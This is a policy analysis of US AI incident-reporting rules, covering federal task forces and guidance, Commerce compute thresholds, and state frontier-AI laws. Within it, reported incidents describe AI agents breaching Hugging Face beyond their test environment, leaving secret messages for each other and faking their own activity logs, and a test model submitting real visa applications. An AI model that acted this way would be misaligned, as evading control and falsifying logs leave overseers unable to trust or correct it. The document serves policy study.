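A promise to inform a government is dependable only if it specifies which events trigger it, which office must be told and by when. The Accord specifies none of these. Company safety policies are even weaker guarantees, because a company can rewrite its own policy, whereas breaking a public pledge signed alongside the president is at least embarrassing. Pistillo and Stix found that companies tended to be late under both. OpenAI's disclosure criteria of September 2026 are more specific about which events qualify, but they cover publication rather than notice to a government.

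Anthropic's handling of the visa applications shows how much discretion the Accord leaves companies over when to disclose. The company found the applications around the time its chief executive signed the Accord, and nothing in the four layers set a deadline for telling the State Department.

### "Not optional"

The administration took a harder line once it heard about the applications. On 4 October Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the defence department; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 9 October the Force declared that AI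 developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". Its leaders then warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The Force cited no law that would make its statement a legal requirement, though it is worded like one. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that officials did not say how they would check compliance or what sanctions they might impose. In effect, the Force used a press statement to demand what the Accord had left to the companies ten days earlier.

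Its leaders can draw on other powers. Kupor said the Force would work with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and also pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* cites legal experts who caution that product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. Those laws mostly punish harm or deception, so a company might not break any of them by hiding a harmless escape by one of its agents. If the escape was harmful, reporting it would mean handing over evidence against itself.

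Kupor also recognised that company notices need checking. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he told CNBC on 12 October, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action.

### The October practices

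*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by NIST, the NSA and CISA on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), wrote NIST's part. The definitions may outlast the rest of the document because they give companies and officials common terms for events that ordinary cybersecurity rules do not always cover.

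In a control incident, an agent breaches its operator's limits through "significant uninstructed actions". The operator may have stated or implied those limits, but they must serve to define the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid on a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use.

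A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The distinction depends on loss of control rather than harm, so an agent that breaks out of its test environment has caused a full incident even if it damages nothing. A near miss might be an agent coming across an open route to the internet and not using it.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both, as the one at Hugging Face was. The agencies' examples also include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders, so the definition would probably cover the German wiki episode, which OpenAI had said was not a security incident. The word "significant" still leaves companies a lot of discretion. The agencies list severity scores among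 the areas for future work.

The last three practices concern reporting, and National Law Review describes them in detail:

- **Affected parties.** The developer tells everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including those the agent merely passed through on the way to its target. It shares timelines and transcripts with the people responding.
- **Government.** The developer first meets any legal duty to report, for instance to CISA or law enforcement. It then voluntarily tells CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near misses, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why.
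- **The public.** The developer shares details where appropriate and "as early as feasible", a phrase that The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* picks out.

Requesting an explanation of the event as well as a report of it is an improvement on a form that covers only which computers an intruder reached. If OpenAI had followed the practices in June, it would have had reason to report the signs of trouble it saw before the Hugging Face breach, at least as near misses, though a company can report such signs only if it recognises them.

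The practices carry no penalties and, according to the agencies, are not legal guidance, but they may still acquire some legal weight. National Law Review predicts that courts will use them as a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and requests for evidence. It also notes that the document does not address legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This advice is sensible for a company worried about lawsuits, but it could leave government engineers with a more guarded account of what went wrong.

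### Building a reporting process

At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the Force assigned Michael to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The Force's recommendations are due 120 days after that meeting, in mid-February 2027. According to a White House account cited by Stan, the participants discussed no new laws or rules. However, MeriTalk (2026) reported that two days after the meeting, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. In the same interview, he called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between companies and government. Hoefer's article of 3 November still described the government as building the system.

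In the meantime, the Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, which will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and serve as the department's main contact for the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six tasks, including guidance on prosecutions but no reporting duty for developers. NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response and may add a part on AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

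For now, a developer can report an incident to CAISSI, the NSA's centre, CISA, the Force itself or whichever agency its agent affected. Michael's system could settle which of them to contact first. CISA also introduced a more detailed incident form on 9 November. Only civilian federal agencies must report, but companies can use the form voluntarily, and what they submit may qualify for protection against disclosure. Among other things, the form includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A test model that fills in real visa applications on a public website does not fit any of these categories well.

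## The US Commerce Department's reporting rule and computing-power thresholds

The United States has tried once to require frontier developers to report to the federal government. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from every company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Commerce Department ran one survey and proposed a permanent rule, which never took effect.

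### A survey under the Defense Production Act

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which already lets a president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order specifically covered tests involving biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. Anyone with a large computing cluster (a set of machines networked to work together) had to report its location and computing power.

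The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose these duties. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. By September it had received initial answers from major developers and computing providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Act forbids publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot judge how frank or useful they were.

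### The rule of September 2024

The bureau then proposed to make the reporting permanent. Under the rule that the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September, a US company or individual would have had to notify the bureau if they were doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second for AI training, with its machines connected at more than 300 gigabits a second

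The order's interim definition of a cluster covered only machines in a single data centre, so a company could have avoided reporting by spreading its machines over two sites. The proposed rule dropped the single-site condition. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the bureau planned a separate survey for those models.

Notices were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order and anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. Companies had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company that had reported once but had nothing more to report still had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. Without those confirmations, officials could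 not have told whether a company had stopped large training runs or only stopped filing.

The duty began when a company planned a training run, rather than when it released a product, so it would have covered internal models and companies with no products.

The timing was less reliable. If a company had planned a four-week May training run by January, it would include the run in that month's notice, and officials could have detailed answers by March. If it instead settled on the run in early April, it would report on 15 April. Answers to questions sent five days later would be due on 20 May, when the model was more than half trained. If the company decided on 16 April, the bureau would not learn of the run until 15 July, when staff could have been using the finished model for six weeks. The rule also did not require companies to report incidents, although the bureau could have asked about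 them.

Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies filed, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. The range is odd for a department that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though Commerce may have known more from the survey than it could publish. It cited a public list by the research group Epoch AI for its remark that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

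### Doubts about the legal basis

Commerce had to explain why a law about defence supplies should cover AI safety tests. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and security software already rely on AI. Commerce said the government therefore needed to know who could build advanced models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work, and what adversaries might do with them.

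In TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said the bureau was "clearly operating within its mandate" when it gathered data on the industry. Castro was less convinced by its concern that foreign adversaries could exploit American models. He thought officials would do better to ask what access adversaries have to all AI models, regardless of origin.

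The Act supports the bureau up to a point. It allows the president to require reports by regulation, and specifically mentions studies of whether American industry can support national defence. A count of companies and clusters easily fits that description, but a test of whether a model can copy itself is harder to include because it has more to do with public safety than with industrial capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the information vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability". This does not help the bureau's case, because that purpose is closer to supervising a product than to surveying suppliers.

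The bureau also asked for advice on how to collect and store what it called extremely sensitive information. Companies had reason to care how this was done, because one office would hold the training plans and security arrangements of every leading American developer.

Comments on the rule closed on 11 October 2024. The rule was still unfinished in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the rule lost its purpose before anyone had settled the legal question. Any president can end a reporting duty that rests on an executive order, but the Defense Production Act did not depend on Biden's order, so a later president could invoke it again.

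### How long it takes to reach the line

A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second would need at least 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters fall well short of their maximum because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilization, a reasonable assumption for a large run, the same job takes 29 days.

Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip when Commerce wrote the rule, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. About 100,000 H100s would therefore reach the cluster threshold.

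| H100 chips | Maximum operations a second | Days to 10^26 at maximum | Days to 10^26 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 11.6 | 29 |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10^19 | 23 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 116 | 289 |

The owner of a cluster of 50,000 H100 chips would not have had to report it, but anyone who used it for a two-month training run would have had to report the run. The cluster's exemption depends on the number format used to measure its speed, which the rule did not specify. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the owner could have argued that the cluster was or was not reportable.

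It is also easy to plan a run that stays just below the training threshold. Researchers estimate the computation for a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers (only those in use for a given piece of text count), and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 34 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is over the 10^26 threshold. With 33 trillion tokens it needs 9.9 × 10^25, which is under. The company can stay below the threshold by using 3% less data, a change its customers would be unlikely to notice.

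After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning. If the company uses another 5 × 10^24 operations for that, the total rises to 1.04 × 10^26. The proposed rule counted both stages as training, but its threshold applied to a "training run", and it did not specify whether a company had to add up successive runs on one model. It also did not mention the computation an older model uses to write training data for a new one. A company could have used either gap to avoid reporting without lying.

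Despite these weaknesses, computing power has an advantage over most other measures. A company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training a model, but nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do until it exists.

### Cloud providers as a second source

Officials can check a developer's report more easily if someone else must report the same information. Many developers rent their computing clusters, and the owner of a rented cluster knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long.

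The cluster reports would have given officials some means of checking what developers reported. Suppose an owner reports a cluster of exactly 10^20 operations a second, and the developer renting all of it reports no training run above 10^26 operations. In 90 days at 40% of its capacity, the cluster performs about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, enough for three runs of 10^26. The developer may still be telling the truth, because companies also need chips for experiments and for answering users' requests. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions an estimate that answering requests took up 44% of OpenAI's computing power. Officials would still have a reason to ask how the cluster was used. The comparison does not work for a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres and would have filed both reports. Officials would then need other evidence, such as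 satellite images or public records.

Biden's order also called for a separate rule requiring American cloud companies to tell Commerce whenever a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Until Commerce worked out a better definition, this meant any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, on a cluster above the order's threshold. Each report would have included at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information and verify their own foreign customers' names, addresses, means of payment and contact details. Cloud companies would have had to stop supplying any reseller that did not report.

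This part of the order was aimed at foreign hackers and had a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Officials would have learned nothing from it about an American developer renting from an American cloud company, which is the case where a second source would be most useful for checking the companies behind the incidents of 2026. Extending the duty to domestic customers would provide that information, but it would require cloud companies to report on some of their largest clients.

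Commerce proposed a rule on cloud companies' foreign customers in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, so the companies never had to file the reports the order described. The identity checks are based on an earlier order, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which dealt with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. The duty to report training runs was introduced by Biden's 2023 order and ended when that order was revoked.

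### Most Claude models of 2026 fell below the line

In 2024 Commerce expected the number of covered companies to grow as AI advanced, and it suggested that updating the thresholds, evidently by raising them, might limit the growth. By the end of 2026 the problem was that advanced models were falling below the thresholds.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published data on how the company's models had improved (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The article also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, announced the same thing that day. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), the figure includes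 reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out a stage of training.

Under the Commerce rule, then, most of the year's new Claude models would not have triggered a report. Anthropic might still have had to report, because a single training run over the threshold would have been enough, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. The bureau's questions would then have concerned the company's dual-use foundation models, a term that the rule defined without any figure for computation. Officials might have used that definition to ask about the smaller models as well, although according to the rule's preamble, the requirements were meant for models that met the technical conditions. Anthropic's statement also covers only released models, not those that only its staff can use, so the computation that went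 into the latter is unknown.

The figures are low mainly because algorithms have improved, and Anthropic was not the first company to benefit. Transformer reported an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computation in pretraining than its predecessor. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier versions, it would have needed about 10^27 operations.

A fixed threshold becomes more lenient every year as training becomes more efficient. If new methods make training three times as efficient, a developer can build a model that used to take 3 × 10^26 operations with 10^26, and a regulator must cut the threshold by two-thirds to keep covering equally capable models. backslashN saw this as very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since a small unmonitored one may soon be enough. Nesov was less alarmed and replied that it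 depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need.

Anthropic called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, which uses that threshold, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish said that reliance on the old threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. That makes the proposal more credible than a call to regulate only other companies, though the claim of greater efficiency also flatters Anthropic.

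If the threshold were 10^25 operations, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach it in 29 days. Many more organisations can afford that, so officials would have to read many more reports, most of them about models well behind the frontier.

According to Faisal, outsiders had long overestimated how much computing power the biggest models took to train. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figures put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. An official relying on public estimates in 2026 might have expected the company to report a model that it was not required to report, and would have had no way to tell whether its silence was lawful.

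### Other ways to decide who reports

Spending is easier to audit than computation because accountants already know how to check invoices and payrolls. A threshold based on a company's total annual spending on AI development would also cover experiments and the generation of training data, and splitting a training run in two would not reduce the total. But a fixed sum buys more computation each year as chips get cheaper, and better algorithms weaken a spending threshold just as they weaken a computing one. Companies that own their data centres can also argue about how much of the cost belongs to training.

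**Revenue** is simpler still, and companies already report it to tax authorities. A revenue test exempts university groups and small firms. But it measures commercial success, so a start-up such as Safe Superintelligence could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model for internal use while having no revenue.

Capability is closest to what governments worry about, but someone has to choose how to measure it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. He wanted developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough, but a regulator could use the same measure to trigger a report. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought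 pretraining loss was much better than computation alone because it reflects gains in efficiency.

Kaplan objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's figures illustrate the problem. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 (lower is better) and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The later o3 had a higher loss of about 0.902 but scored 149. A reporting duty for models with a loss of 0.88 or lower would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3, the more capable model. Developers also measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so a law would need a common test.

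According to Faisal, Kaplan would rather combine an index of finished models' capabilities with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measure the danger more directly. But a company gets the results only after training and usually runs the tests itself, so a duty triggered by high scores could discourage rigorous testing. Kolt and colleagues had the same concern about disclosure rules.

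Naming the companies that must report avoids the need for a computing-power threshold. The January 2024 survey in effect worked this way. Commerce wrote to companies it had already identified and had answers within months, while the rule containing the threshold was still a draft. Officials can also ask a named company about all its models, large or small, released or not. The list would probably need fewer than 20 companies at any one time. However, officials cannot name a company they have not heard of, and a government could use the list to burden companies it dislikes or leave off those it favours.

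Naming companies and setting a threshold can each cover cases the other misses. The government could name the developers it knows about and require them to report on everything they train, and use a threshold of 10^25 operations, or a level of spending, to make unknown developers come forward. A company would only have to cross the threshold once, so it would matter much less if its next model took 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under 10^26.

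## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

After the federal government dropped its reporting rule, three states passed their own laws. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the duties in Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act start on 1 January 2028. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that threshold. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* therefore calls them a de facto national framework.

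### What California makes companies publish

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. The computation counted toward the threshold includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a point the Commerce Department's proposal left open. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

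Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

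A company must follow its own framework and can be fined if it does not. This is the main advance on earlier voluntary safety policies, which companies could ignore without legal penalty. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. However, the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

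A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. These requirements do not apply to a model used only by the company's own staff, because the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.

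### What the state receives in confidence

SB 53 requires large developers to file confidential summaries with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response. The summaries cover any assessment a developer has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing.

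The act does not set a minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a duty of this kind gives companies a reason to assess less, or less rigorously. A large developer's framework must describe how it handles the risks of internal use, and the developer must follow it. The developer therefore could not lawfully skip the assessment altogether, but it could write a framework that promises very little.

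The office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. That permission does not explicitly include the internal-use summaries, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. If a summary described a model that had become very good at designing pathogens, the office would have no clear authority under SB 53 to send the summary to the federal specialists who could assess it. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because filings about unreleased models are perhaps the most likely to bear on national security.

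All these filings, along with incident reports and reports from employees, are exempt from California's public records law. The act also protects employees who make reports. A large developer that fails to file, violates its framework or makes a materially false statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. For the smallest company in this class, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

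Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A start-up with billions from investors and no revenue that hid an incident would break the law but owe no fine under the act. California does not require developers to register, so the state must work out itself which companies have crossed the computing threshold.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

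A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of the office. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
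- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring

The last kind also requires that the deception happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The other three kinds all require actual harm, so only this one can oblige a developer to report before someone gets hurt, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. If someone stole the weights of even the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report it to California until the theft injured somebody or led to a catastrophe.

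### "Did not meet the threshold"

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of these definitions. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

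Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have applied. Arnold and Llerena analyzed that clause in July, when little was public. They thought OpenAI's agents might have used deception, though the agents may simply have used every means available to finish their task. They also thought the exception for evaluations probably did not help OpenAI, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. Their main doubt was whether the breach met the last condition, since it caused limited financial harm and no injuries, while the act's definition refers to mass casualties.

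The evidence of deception has become stronger since then. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The last condition is also more open to interpretation than the officials' answer suggests. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control, and the breach was a small example of both. An official who wanted the report could have argued that the breach showed an increased risk of something much worse, but California took the narrower view. If McCandlish is right that the 10^26 threshold had already excluded the incident, the wording of the four definitions does not matter.

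Under the act, the developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies. It has to judge what counts as deception and how much a risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can answer these questions without the information a report is supposed to produce. A company with good lawyers will usually find a reason to doubt that an event meets every condition.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," Wiener told Mission Local, because several of that bill's provisions could have led to a report. He said critics who had dismissed the risks as science fiction were wrong. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed.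 While SB 53 was pending, a California Assembly committee noted that it was much narrower than SB 1047 and took a "very light-touch approach".

In early September, Wiener joined state legislators Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois in asking the leading companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. All three states had a frontier AI law by then. The laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, so the breach probably would not have qualified as one in New York or Illinois either.

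### Nothing public so far

California has published nothing about what companies have sent it under SB 53, including how many incident reports or internal-use summaries it has received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report to the legislature and the governor is due on 1 January 2027. California's register of agency reports lists the deadline but no filed report. The act requires the report to include "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

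The annual report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many the office received. It may also contain little about incidents. If the breach of Hugging Face did not qualify, few other events of 2026 probably did. A total of zero could mean either that companies reported everything they had to or that they missed or hid several incidents. If the total is two or three, the office will struggle to describe the incidents without revealing which companies were involved.

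The Department of Technology must separately recommend, by the same deadline, whether California should change its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. They mostly cannot now, because only the developer knows how much computation it used.

### New York: registration and a financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. It differs mainly in how the state will administer it. According to a guide in National Law Review, a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will run it from inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

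Large developers operating in New York must register by 1 January 2027 through an online portal, which is already open. They must renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially. This will give the state a current list of large developers and a contact at each, which California's act does not provide for. After notice and a hearing, the department can penalise developers $1,000 a day for false or missing registration details.

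New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The period starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. California's act allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define that word. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay reporting until it finishes investigating. It still leaves open whether an on-call engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, a question that OpenAI's early warnings made relevant in practice.

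New York requires companies to file summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter unless the office agrees to a different schedule, while California lets the company choose its schedule. New York's filings will still be slow. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If New York's timetable had applied that year, the first summary that could have covered the model would have been due on 30 April. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so officials could have read about it in the press three weeks before the deadline.

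Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The attorney general's office announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the act took effect.

### Illinois: an auditor's report as well

Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in the country to require annual independent audits. From 2028, each large developer must have an outside auditor check whether it complies with its own safety framework. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the company publishes a redacted summary, and the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

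The audit gives a state a source other than the company's own account, but the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. A developer that promised weekly searches of its logs would fail if it searched monthly, while one that promised no searches would pass. An annual audit will also miss most of what happens to a model that its developer retrains every few weeks.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, and on the day the state's House passed it without a dissenting vote, the company released a governance framework designed to match all three states' laws. This support fits a broader pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules, found that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

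| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
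| Registration or disclosure statement | None | By 1 January 2027 | Annual, from 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |

### Summaries without the evidence

A California incident report only has to contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to.

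If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable, OpenAI could have complied with a report of a few sentences. It could have left out all the warning signs of May, June and early July. It would not have had to explain how the test environment worked, what the agents' instructions were or how long the company took to notice. Arnold and Llerena think officials would need these details, among others, to judge how worried to be. The public learned many of them because OpenAI chose to publish a technical report and to let METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigate. Even those investigators saw only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

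The internal-use filings have the same weakness. A company tests its model, assesses the results and sends the state only a summary of the assessment. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to request the assessment, the test results or the logs. False statements are illegal, but an official with only the summary has little chance of spotting one, and the act excuses a mistaken statement made reasonably and in good faith. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether governments can verify what AI laws require companies to show, gives SB 53 its worst rating on this point because a developer can comply fully and still leave the state unable to check its claims. It rates Singapore's AI Verify scheme higher because outsiders can rerun the tests, although those tests cover simpler matters such as bias and robustness.

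Evidence may be gone by the time investigators look for it. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require incident reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. California requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but this rule does not cover the transcripts of an agent's actions, which an investigator would most want.

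There is a serious argument for keeping the filings short. State offices are small and have few people who could interpret a frontier model's test results. Arnold and Llerena, who want much fuller reports, accept that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy for questions of national security. OpenAI's own review ran to billions of records, and a disaster agency could not read files on that scale. Holding them would also make the agency an attractive target for anyone who wanted to know how the leading developers secure their models. With a short summary, a small staff at least knows where to direct its questions.

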